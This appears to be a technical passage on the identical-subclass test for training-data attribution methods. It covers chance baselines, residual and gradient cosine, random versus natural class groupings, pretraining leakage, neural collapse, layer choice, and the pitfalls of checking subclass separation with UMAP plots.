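The formula $m/K$ assumes that subclasses are the same size in both the training data and the test sample. If they are not, let $\pi_s$ be the share of training examples in subclass $s$, $\Pi_s$ the share of training examples in the superclass that contains $s$, and $q_s$ the share of test examples in $s$ after the filter. The random baseline is then $\sum_s q_s \pi_s$, and the superclass-only baseline is $\sum_s q_s \pi_s / \Pi_s$.

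These baselines can be much higher than the simple values. If each of two superclasses consists of a common subclass with 90% of its examples and a rare one with 10%, and the test data have the same mix, the superclass-only baseline is 0.82. It would be 0.50 if the four subclasses were equal in size.

The filter on correct predictions usually has a smaller effect. Suppose the model in the three-seven split is right on 75% of examples from the smaller superclass and 95% from the larger one. The smaller superclass makes up 25% of the test instead of 30%, and the superclass-only baseline falls from 0.20 to 0.19. In a five-five split, the baseline stays at 0.20 whatever the model gets wrong, because a random pick within either superclass is right one time in five.

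### With two superclasses, the residual carries only the label

The residual cosine, which lets gradient cosine pass the identical-class test so reliably, gives no help with subclasses when there are two superclasses. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the model's probabilities for the two superclasses, so that $p_A + p_B = 1$. The residual, which is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, is

$$r = (p_A - 1,\; p_B) = p_B\,(-1,\, 1)$$

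for an example labelled A, and

$$r = (p_A,\; p_B - 1) = -p_A\,(-1,\, 1)$$

for an example labelled B. Every residual lies on the same line. Its direction depends only on the label, and its length depends on how unsure the model is. The cosine ignores length, so it is exactly +1 when two examples have the same label and exactly −1 when they differ.

For instance, if the model gives a test photograph of a cat the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), its residual is (−0.1, 0.1). A training photograph of a truck with probabilities (0.6, 0.4) has the residual (−0.4, 0.4), and a training photograph of another cat with probabilities (0.99, 0.01) has the residual (−0.01, 0.01). Both training residuals have a cosine similarity of 1 with the test residual, so this measure cannot rank the cat above the truck.

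When Hanawa and colleagues scored training examples by the residual cosine alone, the success rate on the identical-subclass test was around chance. They report this as an observation, but it follows algebraically when there are two superclasses, because every training example in the correct superclass ties for first place. The relevant chance level is therefore the superclass-only baseline. Anyone repeating the check should break ties at random, since most software returns the first of several equal maxima. If the training data are sorted by class, the top-scored example would then come from the same subclass every time.

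The result also limits what the label can contribute to gradient cosine in a deep network. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the network's two outputs before the softmax. By the chain rule, the loss gradient of an example is

$$g_z = p_B\,\nabla_\theta (f_B - f_A) \quad\text{or}\quad g_z = -p_A\,\nabla_\theta (f_B - f_A),$$

depending on whether its label is A or B. Dividing by the gradient's length removes the probabilities. Gradient cosine therefore equals the cosine between the gradients of $f_B - f_A$ for the two inputs, with its sign reversed if the labels differ. If gradient cosine ranks cats above trucks for a photograph of a cat, the preference has to come from those output gradients, which do not depend on the labels of the two examples.

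If the tester uses only the gradient for the output layer's weights, as people often do to save computation, the score reduces further to plus or minus the cosine between the last-layer representations, so the ranking within the correct superclass is exactly the same as for last-layer cosine.

#### Three or more superclasses

With more superclasses, the residual can contain some information about the subclass, because it also reflects how the model divides the remaining probability. Suppose cats and trucks are in A, dogs are in B and automobiles are in C. The model may assign a little probability to B for a cat and to C for a truck.

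If a test cat has probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the cosine between its residual and that of a training cat with (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) is about 0.999. For a training truck with (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), the cosine is about 0.82. The residuals alone would rank the training cat above the truck, even though all three photographs have the label A. Two superclasses make a cleaner test for this reason.

### Random or meaningful groups

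Hanawa and colleagues motivate the test with natural hierarchies such as the one in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so each broad class contains several narrower ones. In their experiments, however, they assigned classes to A and B at random.

Yolcu and colleagues argue for grouping subclasses at random, so that those in a superclass have nothing in common except the label. The most relevant training example should then come from the test example's own subclass. Random grouping also deals with the objection that a user might accept a frog as support for calling a cat an animal, because it's hard to see why a truck would support putting a cat in superclass A.

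A network trained to sort CIFAR-10's ten classes into six animals and four vehicles might rely on features that many members of a group share, such as fur or wheels, without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. If an attribution method then cites a training image of a dog to explain the prediction "animal" for a cat, it fails the test, even though it may have described the network correctly. A random split that puts cats and dogs in different groups requires the network to distinguish them.

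Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) provide some evidence in *Hypernym Bias* that networks treat the two kinds of group differently. They trained several image classifiers on the 1,000 fine classes of ImageNet and tracked their accuracy across epochs (passes through the training data). They mapped each prediction to a broader WordNet category, and also to a random group of the same size. The networks neared their final accuracy on the WordNet categories within the first few epochs and learned the finer distinctions later. But accuracy on the random groups, after correcting for lucky guesses, rose at the same relative pace as accuracy on the fine classes.

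This fits the idea that a network can recognize a natural superclass by shared features, but a random one only through its individual members. The evidence is indirect because Malashin and colleagues trained on the fine labels, which the identical-subclass test withholds. A tester still has to check whether each model trained on merged labels keeps the subclasses apart.

Random groups can also be harder to learn, at least for simple models. On MNIST, logistic regression classified 92% of images correctly with ten digits, but only 88% with two random groups of five. If the ten-digit predictions had been converted to groups, about 96% would have been correct, because some errors would have stayed within a group. With two classes, logistic regression can draw only one flat boundary, which rarely separates a random set of digits cleanly from the rest. The vehicle measurements and the Segment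 data show similar drops, from 0.77 to 0.73 and from 0.97 to 0.90.

Random groups also differ a lot. There are 126 ways to divide ten classes into two groups of five, and cats and dogs share a group in 56 of them. Those splits are harder for an attribution method, since the network can predict the group correctly without separating two animals that look alike. A single split can therefore make a method look better or worse by luck, so each repeat should use a new random split.

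Random grouping is the better default for comparing attribution methods, because a failure is harder to excuse. Natural groups make sense when the real application has them, as when a model sorts X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal" and a doctor wants to see a case of the same disease. A tester can also run both, following Malashin and colleagues, by comparing the natural split of six animals and four vehicles with random splits of six and four. The baselines are the same, so a difference in success rates would reflect the meaning of the groups.

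### How many superclasses, and how large

The number of superclasses can range from two to the number of original classes. At the upper limit, nothing is hidden and the test becomes the identical-class test on correct predictions. Each additional superclass puts more information about the original class into the label, so the superclass-only baseline is lowest with two superclasses. With five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, it is already 0.50, which leaves less room to distinguish good methods from poor ones.

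The test is more informative on a dataset with ten or more original classes. With four classes grouped into two superclasses, the superclass-only baseline is already 0.50.

Uneven groups don't change the baseline, but they can make part of the test trivial. If a superclass contains only one original class, any method that returns a training example with the right label passes on every test example from that superclass. Splitting the four AGNews topics into groups of one and three would make a quarter of the test trivial.

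Uneven groups also unbalance the labels. In a three-seven split, a model that always predicts the larger superclass is right 70% of the time, and the filter would remove every test example from the smaller superclass. Step 3 therefore measures accuracy separately for each superclass.

Hanawa and colleagues say they randomly assigned classes to A or B, without saying that the groups were equal. Tossing a coin for each of ten classes would produce a five-five split only about a quarter of the time. A three-seven split would be nearly as common, and a model that always predicted the larger group would be right 62% of the time on average. The 71% accuracy that logistic regression reached on CIFAR-10 is not impressive compared with that. Shuffling the ten classes and cutting the list in half avoids the problem by making the groups equal.

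### Training from scratch or from a pretrained model

Pretraining can expose the network to the subclass labels that the test is supposed to hide. Suppose a tester trains a network on all ten CIFAR-10 labels, then replaces its output layer with a two-way one and continues training on the merged labels. The first stage teaches the network to separate cats from trucks, and a short second stage may leave most of that separation in place.

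Hanawa and colleagues do not say which labels they used to pretrain their CIFAR-10 models for the identical-subclass test in their 2021 experiments, so it is unclear whether the subclasses stayed hidden. Pretraining on the merged labels would have hidden them, but reusing the networks from the identical-class test would have exposed the models to the subclass labels.

The accuracies are consistent with a leak, but a network pretrained on merged labels could also have reached them. If the ten classes are randomly merged into two groups of five, a ten-class network with an accuracy of 0.72, like the small convolutional network, would choose the correct group about 0.84 of the time, because on average four ninths of its errors would stay within the correct group. The small network's actual accuracy on the merged labels was 0.84. For MobileNetV2, the same calculation gives 0.94, and the actual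 accuracy was 0.92.

The doubt mainly affects the CIFAR-10 results for the two neural networks, which warrant caution. Hanawa and colleagues describe pretraining only for CIFAR-10. The doubt matters little for logistic regression because the model has no hidden layers that could keep the old distinctions, and its loss is convex, so a fully trained model depends little on where it started.

Even if the fine labels leaked in these cases, a comparison between methods would still be informative about networks that had seen those labels, because all the methods ranked training examples for the same networks. But a high success rate would not show that a method can find subclasses that a network learned without the fine labels.

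Pretraining on another dataset raises the same concern. ImageNet's classes include "tabby cat", so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from labels that separate cats from trucks, even if the CIFAR-10 labels group them together.

Training from scratch on the merged labels is the safest choice. Hanawa and colleagues pretrained to make up for a small training set, but a tester can train on all 50,000 photographs and rank all of them. For the small convolutional network, the stored gradients would take about 2.4 gigabytes. If a larger network makes this impractical, pretraining on the merged labels also keeps the subclasses hidden.

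A tester who must start from a model trained on fine labels can measure the leak by training a second network on the same data and split, but with merged labels from the beginning. If a method's success rate is much higher on the first network, the fine labels probably account for much of the difference.

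## When a trained model keeps subclasses apart internally

A model trained on merged labels never sees the subclass labels, so it may not learn to tell the subclasses apart. If it represents cats and trucks identically, even a method that describes the model faithfully can fail to rank training cats above training trucks for a test image of a cat. A low success rate therefore counts against a method only if the model's hidden representations distinguish the subclasses.

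A faithful method's best possible success rate depends on how many subclasses the network separates. Suppose $K$ subclasses of equal size fall into $G$ groups, and the network separates the groups but not the subclasses within them. A method that uses only the hidden representations can find the right group, but it has to guess within it. By the same calculation as for the superclass-only baseline, its best expected success rate is $G/K$. With two superclasses of five CIFAR-10 classes each, this ceiling is 0.20 if the network separates only the superclasses, and 0.90 if it separates every class except cats and horses, which it confuses with each other. The same success rate, such as 0.55, could therefore be close to the ceiling for one network and far below it for another.

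Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge the requirement and write that any explanation will fail the test if the model ignores subclasses, but methods that use the input can be exceptions. Comparing raw pixels does not involve the model, and a gradient score can use the input because the gradient for the first layer's weights contains it. Such methods can exceed the ceiling, but they then succeed because of the images, not because of distinctions the network has made.

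### Why merged labels can erase the differences

The training loss gives the network no direct reason to separate subclasses. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the loss on the original labels into the loss on the merged labels and a term for errors within a superclass. For a photograph of a cat in superclass A, cross entropy gives

$$-\log p(\text{cat}) = -\log p(A) - \log p(\text{cat} \mid A).$$

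If a ten-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and superclass A as a whole a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.51, of which 0.11 comes from the superclass and 0.41 from the choice of class within it. A network trained on merged labels minimizes only the first term, so it can reach a loss near zero without distinguishing a cat from a truck.

Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, suggests that networks may discard the distinction between subclasses. Late in training, after a network classifies every training example correctly, the last-layer representations of examples with the same label converge to one point, and the points for different labels become equally distant from one another. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this process as suppressing all other information about the class.

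The usual measure of collapse compares the spread within labels to the spread between them. For $m$ superclasses, it is

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{m}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance of the representations around their label's mean, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the label means around the overall mean. The symbol $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used when a matrix has no inverse. The measure approaches zero as the network collapses.

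Complete collapse would make the identical-subclass test useless for last-layer scores. Every training example labelled A would have the same last-layer vector, so all of them would tie for first place by distance, cosine or dot product. Breaking the ties at random would give the same result as the baseline that uses only the superclass.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that collapse often occurs on the training examples but not on new ones. A ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training set while its representations of test photographs remained spread out. That spread does not help the identical-subclass test, because the test ranks training examples against each other, and if they all sit at one point, they are equally far from any test photograph. A tester should therefore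 look for separation among the training examples, not just among held-out ones.

### Why a collapsed layer can still contain subclasses

Real networks train for a limited time and only approach collapse, so small differences remain. A ranking can use these differences however small they are. Let $\mu$ be the mean representation of a superclass, $\mu + \varepsilon_i$ the representation of training example $i$, and $\mu + v$ that of the test example. The squared distance between the two examples is

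$$\lVert v \rVert^2 - 2\langle v, \varepsilon_i \rangle + \lVert \varepsilon_i \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every training example in the superclass, so the ranking depends only on the offsets $\varepsilon_i$. When these offsets are tiny, the middle term determines the ranking. The top-ranked training example for a test cat is then also a cat if the test cat's offset $v$ points in roughly the same direction as the training cats' offsets. If the remaining offsets are mostly noise, the ranking is close to random.

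Mathematical explanations of neural collapse usually cannot predict which of these happens, because they assume training can move each example's representation anywhere, regardless of the input. In a real network, two similar photographs pass through the same weights and tend to get similar representations.

#### Recovering ten classes from five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether the remaining differences follow the original classes. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. The pairs are based on the order in which the dataset lists its classes, so they have little to do with meaning. They then trained a ResNet-18 on only the five merged labels.

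The main results come from a run with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, which keeps the weights small. The last layer collapsed towards five points by the usual measures, but after 350 epochs, two photographs of the same original class were still closer on average than two photographs from different classes in the same pair. The difference remained visible after 1,000 epochs.

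To measure how much of the original labelling remained, Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct it:

1. They took the last-layer representations of the training photographs and reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours near.
2. Within each superclass, they divided the points into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of two centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
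3. They used the resulting ten clusters as labels and trained a linear classifier on the full last-layer representations.
4. They tested this classifier on the original ten-class test set. Clusters have no names, so they tried every way of matching clusters to classes and reported the best accuracy.

The classifier labeled more than 93% of the test photographs correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Choosing the best matching can raise the accuracy slightly but can't explain 93%, since clusters unrelated to the original classes would give only about 50%. The procedure required knowing that each superclass had two subclasses. It also used whole clusters, whereas the identical-subclass test depends on the single nearest training example, so the 93% does not directly predict the success rate on that test.

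#### Where the recovery weakened or failed

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine combinations of three learning rates and three weight-decay rates. Some combinations produced clearer subclasses than others. They also found the subclass structure with random pairs of classes and with DenseNet-121, another image network.

VGG-18, an older design, was the exception. Its last layer did not separate the original classes within a pair even early in training, and the researchers could not explain why. Hui and colleagues report that in some of their runs on CIFAR-10, VGG networks did not collapse fully even on training examples. The two studies used different set-ups, but together they suggest that the variation within a label, which NC1 measures, need not have anything to do with subclasses.

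How well the subclasses separated also depended on whether the groups were natural or random. A ResNet-18 trained on the 20 natural superclasses of CIFAR-100 separated only some of their subclasses. Among the vehicles, it mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept both apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues merged the 100 classes into 20 random groups, the subclasses separated much better.

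They also prove that separation can arise in a simplified case, where a network with one hidden layer is trained on inputs from four Gaussian clusters, two for each of two labels. After a certain number of training steps, two examples from the same cluster very probably have much more similar representations than two examples from different clusters with the same label. The neurons respond more to what the examples in a cluster have in common than to the noise in single examples. The theorem applies only when the number of input dimensions is much larger than the cube of the number of training examples. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, which would allow fewer than 15 examples. The theorem also covers only a limited period of training, so it does not guarantee that the separation lasts.

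### Dataset, architecture and loss

In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) studied larger photographs and more varied networks. They used BREEDS, a set of hierarchies that groups ImageNet classes by visual similarity as well as meaning. Their three datasets have 13, 17 and 26 superclasses, with four subclasses each. They trained the networks on the superclasses, then clustered the networks' representations of validation photographs within each superclass.

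With natural groups, the clusters matched the subclasses poorly. Purity is the share of photographs that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. In the layer before VGG-16's output, purity was 0.36 to 0.38 on the three datasets. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so four random clusters of equal size would already have a purity of about 0.31.

Nguyen and Kornblith then randomly regrouped the subclasses of the 13-superclass dataset, keeping four in each superclass. Subclass recovery improved greatly in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, especially near the end of the networks. Their explanation is that a network may learn separate features for subclasses with little in common, which supports using random groups in the identical-subclass test.

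The table compares the networks on the natural and shuffled versions. Recovery is the adjusted mutual information between the clusters and the true subclasses, which measures their agreement after correcting for chance.

| Network | Superclass accuracy, natural | Superclass accuracy, shuffled | Recovery of subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 88.3% | Tends to rise with depth and peak at the end |
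| VGG-16 | 86.3% | 76.5% | Peaks at the first of three fully connected layers |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 86.6% | 78.1% | Peak about as high as without it, but in an earlier layer |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 81.3% | 72.6% | Peak below ResNet-50 on both, and below VGG-16 on the shuffled version |

Accuracy on the merged labels does not reliably predict how well a network separates subclasses. Every network became less accurate after the shuffle, but subclasses became easier to recover in both networks used for this comparison. Subclasses were harder to recover from the transformer than from ResNet-50, but the transformer was also 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate, so the gap in recovery may come from how well it learned the task rather than from its design.

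VGG-16 recovered subclasses on the shuffled data, but VGG-18 did not on CIFAR-10. Different data, training settings and layers could all explain the difference. Yang and colleagues looked only at the last layer, while VGG-16 recovered subclasses best in an earlier layer.

Nguyen and Kornblith trained ResNet-50 with squared error instead of cross entropy. Recovery was similar through most of the network but dropped in the later layers, steeply on the shuffled data. A tester who uses last-layer scores therefore has good reason to stay with cross entropy.

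Repeated runs of the same network had similar recovery scores but often formed quite different clusters. Clusters agreed much better across runs in the last layers after training on shuffled groups. A plot from one run is therefore weak evidence about other runs, so each repeat of the test needs its own check.

### When to stop training

During training, representations tend to group by original class before they group by merged label. In the experiment with five pairs, photographs of the same original class had already moved together by epoch 20, and the two classes in a pair converged only later. Yang and colleagues saw the same order when they split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels: the network first formed ten clusters and only later moved towards twenty.

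*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) followed such a change for much longer in small transformers. In the simplest experiment, each of 800 inputs had one of two colours and one of four shapes, and each of the eight labels stood for one combination. Nothing in the labels indicated that "red circle" and "red square" shared a colour. Even so, at epoch 30 the last layer of the largest model represented inputs that shared a colour or shape as similar. By epoch 10,000 this pattern had weakened, and the representations mainly reflected whether two inputs had the same label.

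Larger models showed both stages more strongly. In a harder task based on nested phrases, narrow models kept more of the early structure than wider ones did. But a smaller network does not reliably preserve the structure, because in the simplest experiment the small models also formed less of it to begin with.

This evidence is only indirect for the identical-subclass test, because Zhao and colleagues measured similarity between inputs with different labels, while the test depends on differences between inputs with the same label. Their tasks are also artificial. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the structure seen in earlier image experiments is also temporary, but the ResNet-18 still had it after 1,000 epochs.

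They also studied a simple model without the transformer's layers. When the model rescaled every representation to length one, structure based on the labels replaced the early structure. Without rescaling, the early structure remained even at the end of training. Whether subclasses survive may therefore depend on architectural details as well as training time.

Nguyen and Kornblith found a different pattern again on the shuffled dataset, where recovery in most layers of VGG-16 hardly changed after epoch 100 of 400 but was still rising at the end in the last fully connected layers. Stopping early would have made those layers worse for the test.

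No single number of epochs is safe across studies, because the number of weight updates per epoch varies. In the experiment with colours and shapes, the model updated its weights once per epoch, so epoch 30 came after 30 updates. A network that trains on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 photographs makes about 390 updates in its first epoch.

It is safer to save the model at several points during training and measure subclass separation at each. The tester can then choose a saved model that keeps the subclasses apart and whose accuracy on the merged labels has levelled off. The tester should make this choice before computing any success rates, since choosing the model on which a favoured method does best would bias the comparison. Training far beyond perfect accuracy on the training set does not benefit the test and may increase collapse. If the aim is to evaluate explanations of a model already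 in use, its training is fixed, and poor separation is a reason not to rely on the test.

The size of the training set may also matter. Hui and colleagues found weaker collapse on the training examples with larger training sets, which is another reason to train on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

### Other evidence that coarse labels leave detail

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch on ImageNet with between 2 and 64 broad classes. They created the classes by repeatedly splitting the photographs in half along the main directions of variation in an existing network's representations. With eight classes, each label carries at most three bits of information.

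Networks trained on as few as eight classes had representations that resembled activity in the human and macaque visual cortex at least as closely as those of a network trained on 1,000 classes. They also agreed better than the 1,000-class network with human judgments of similarity among 1,854 kinds of object. A network that had reduced each broad class to a single point would have difficulty reaching such agreement. But Mehta and Bonner did not try to recover subclasses, and they compared each network's best-matching layer, which may not be the last.

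*BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that after extensive training, a model of living species still represented differences between individuals of one species, in directions at right angles to the differences between species. Variation in those directions can survive because it does not interfere with telling the species apart. The model had 952,000 classes and learned to match images with text descriptions of each organism's biological classification, so the usual conditions for neural collapse did not hold. A classifier with two superclasses is much closer to those conditions.

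### The last layer and all layers

Hanawa and colleagues' 2021 results show how much the choice of layer can matter. The table gives their success rates on the identical-subclass test for cosine similarity over the raw input, the last hidden layer, and all hidden layers joined. The baselines assume subclasses of equal size.

| Dataset and network | Superclass-only baseline | Raw input | Last layer | All layers |
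|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| AGNews, Bi-LSTM | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| TREC, Bi-LSTM | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Segment, fully connected network | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Vehicle, fully connected network | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

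On the identical-subclass test with MobileNetV2, last-layer cosine did little better than a pixel comparison, while all-layer cosine had more than twice the success rate of last-layer cosine. On the identical-class test, where the network trained on the ten original labels, last-layer cosine had a success rate of 1.00. So the last layer closely followed the training labels in that test but retained little about the hidden subclasses in the other. The all-layer result shows that the network had learned the subclasses and that cosine could detect them, which a tester who looked only at the last layer might miss.

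Differences between layers offer a likely explanation. Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, measured the spread within and between labels at every layer of several networks. The within-label share of the total spread fell with depth and, from a certain layer onwards, stayed below about a fifth. The researchers call these layers collapsed. Hui and colleagues found early signs of the same pattern, which they call cascading collapse. In Zhao and colleagues' simplest task, earlier and intermediate layers could also keep structure that faded from the last layer. Joining all layers brings back information that the final ones have lost.

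Early layers also stay closer to the raw input, so a high all-layer score may depend little on what the network learned. On MNIST, all-layer cosine ranked the training examples similarly in a trained network and a random one, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Its success rate of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that training separated the digits, especially since raw pixels reached 0.95. For MobileNetV2, the correlation was 0.02 and raw pixels reached 0.29, so most of its 0.71 success rate must come from learned features.

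The possible leak from pretraining is another explanation for the gap between layers. If MobileNetV2 was first trained on the ten original classes, its earlier layers could have kept those distinctions while the last layer adapted to the two superclasses.

Later layers sometimes separate subclasses better than earlier ones. In ResNet-50, subclass recovery tended to peak at the end of the network, and Yang and colleagues recovered the ten CIFAR-10 classes from the last layer alone. Joining all layers also gives more weight to those with many or large activations, which may not separate subclasses best. Scoring each layer separately avoids this and shows which layers keep the subclasses apart.

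A separation check should use the same layers as the attribution method. Hanawa and colleagues checked separation on all hidden layers joined, which supports using the test for all-layer scores. Their check doesn't show that the last layer of MobileNetV2 kept the subclasses apart, so the success rate of 0.32 could be near the best any faithful last-layer method can achieve.

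## How to check subclass separation with cluster plots and numbers

A tester can check whether a network separates subclasses by plotting its activations or by measuring the separation directly. Hanawa and colleagues made their plots with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions and is designed to keep near neighbours close together. A plot shows which subclasses overlap, but UMAP can exaggerate small gaps and obscure real ones, so the measurements are a better basis for a decision.

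### Making the plot

1. Run the trained network on its training examples and save the activations of every hidden layer.
2. Flatten each layer's activations into a vector and join the vectors end to end.
3. Take the examples of one superclass and reduce their joined vectors to two dimensions with UMAP.
4. Colour each point by its hidden subclass.
5. Repeat for the other superclasses.

If the plot preserves the relevant structure, cats and trucks appear in separate regions of colour when the network separates them, and as an even mixture when it does not. Plotting each superclass by itself helps because the network has learned to separate A from B, and that gap can dominate a joint plot. UMAP software can also use labels to arrange the points, so the tester should give it only the activations.

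### How UMAP places the points

UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) first links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the original space. It then moves the points on the page until linked points lie close together and unlinked points lie apart.

The link from point $i$ to its neighbour $j$ has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. UMAP chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights from each point add up to $\log_2 k$, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. Points in sparse regions therefore have links as strong as points in crowded ones, and much of the information about absolute distance disappears at this stage.

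The two ends of a link can give it different weights, which UMAP combines as $w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij}w_{ji}$. Weights of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, become 0.6. Writing $w_{ij}$ for the combined weight from here on, the second stage minimizes

$$-\sum_{i,j} \big[\, w_{ij} \log v_{ij} + (1 - w_{ij}) \log (1 - v_{ij}) \,\big], \qquad v_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\,\delta_{ij}^{2b}},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the distance on the page and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. To save time, UMAP picks links and unlinked points at random as it goes, so two runs on the same data can produce different plots.

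#### Neighbour count, minimum distance and starting positions

The neighbour count $k$ sets how local the view is. *Basic UMAP Parameters*, in the UMAP documentation, plots 800 random points from four dimensions. With two neighbours, the plot breaks into short chains and isolated points. With 200, it shows the overall arrangement but loses fine detail. The default is 15. For a subclass check, the count should be well below the number of examples in each subclass. The Vehicle training set has about 106 examples per subclass, so with 200 neighbours, at least 95 of each point's neighbours would come from other subclasses.

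The minimum distance setting controls how tightly UMAP may pack points in the plot, with lower values producing clumpier plots. The default is 0.1, and the UMAP software's GitHub page recommends values between 0.001 and 0.5. McInnes and colleagues consider this setting essentially aesthetic, and it does not change the links between neighbours, so a compact cluster is not evidence of strong separation.

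Starting positions matter more. By default, UMAP starts from a spectral layout, a rough overall arrangement calculated from the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the links. The second stage refines this layout. In *Initialization Is Critical for Preserving Global Data Structure in Both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), Kobak and Linderman plotted 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. UMAP produced a circle when it started from a spectral layout, but a tangle with several breaks when it started from random positions.

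They also compared the two starts on three large datasets of single-cell measurements. Distances in the plot correlated with distances in the original space at 0.70, 0.57 and 0.30 with a spectral start, and at 0.41, 0.38 and 0.14 with a random start. In one of the randomly started plots, T cells, a type of immune cell, no longer lay together. A tester who saw a subclass split like this might wrongly conclude that the network represents it as two groups. Even the better correlations are modest, so the distance between two clusters in the plot is a poor measure of how differently the network represents them.

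*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation. The second stage makes only local adjustments, so it largely preserves a good overall arrangement but cannot recover one from random positions. Another common starting point is principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance. PCA worked for the circle, but *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025) shows examples where UMAP kept the overall structure from a spectral start and lost it from a PCA start. The default spectral start is therefore the safest choice.

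### The 2021 plots

Hanawa and colleagues counted a model as capturing the subclasses if the joined activations of its hidden layers formed clusters. They found fairly clear clusters for MNIST and TREC, and clusters with vague boundaries for CIFAR-10 and AGNews. They concluded that their models captured the subclasses, though perhaps imperfectly.

They judged the plots by eye and set no threshold for how much mixing would be too much. Their standard was also low, as they noted only that examples from different subclasses were not mixed completely at random. Their written description does not mention the Vehicle or Segment plots. Logistic regression has no hidden layers to plot, so the check could not cover six of the thirteen combinations of dataset and model.

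The networks described as "vague" here differ greatly in how easily their subclasses can be found. All-layer cosine only slightly beat the superclass-only baseline on AGNews, but its success rate was more than three times the baseline on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2.

### False and exaggerated clusters

McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP can find structure in random noise. When they ran it with low neighbour counts on points drawn uniformly from a cube, it produced false structure. They also advise care with fewer than 500 points, because UMAP's approximations work less well on small datasets. The whole Vehicle training set is below that size, and so would be at least one of Segment's two superclasses if plotted separately.

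Running UMAP several times is a useful check, but agreement between runs shows only that UMAP is stable on those particular points, and the pattern may still not be real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes repeated runs on 31 datasets with the default settings. In an artificial dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. For random points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, 1,000 runs gave almost the same picture, with dense and sparse patches that the distribution does not have.

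The paper recommends making small changes to the data before each run. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patterns without greatly affecting the usual measures of plot quality, but more noise damaged local detail. A tester can also draw a different subsample each time and check whether the same subclasses stay separate.

Colouring the points by subclass gives some protection against clusters made of noise, since a random clump would normally contain mixed colours. It gives less protection against exaggerated gaps. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes a large study of human genomes whose UMAP plot coloured people by self-reported race. The plot seemed to show well-defined groups, and critics objected that it falsely implied that race is biologically determined. Although the colours did not come from UMAP, it had made the differences between groups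 look much sharper than they were.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves how far such exaggeration can go in t-SNE, a close relative of UMAP. For any dataset with well-separated clusters, there is another whose clusters are barely separated but which can produce exactly the same t-SNE plots. This is because adding the same amount to every squared distance does not affect t-SNE. Suppose all examples of one subclass are at distance 1 from each other and at distance 3 from the examples of another. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10 and about 10.4, which leaves almost no gap between the subclasses, but t-SNE treats the two datasets the same.

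UMAP does not have this property exactly. Bergam and colleagues ran it on a dataset of 2,638 cells and on a version with much weaker separation. The clusters were in different positions, but the two plots looked broadly similar.

This exaggeration matters less for the identical-subclass test than for many other uses, because the altered dataset keeps the order of the neighbours. In the example, the nearest neighbour of every cat is still a cat, whether the trucks are at distance 3 or 10.4. An attribution method that ranks by distance would return the same training examples in both cases.

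### Clusters that the plot hides

A plot can also hide real separation. Two dimensions have much less room than the thousands in a hidden layer, and *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) notes that the resulting crowding can make distinct clusters overlap.

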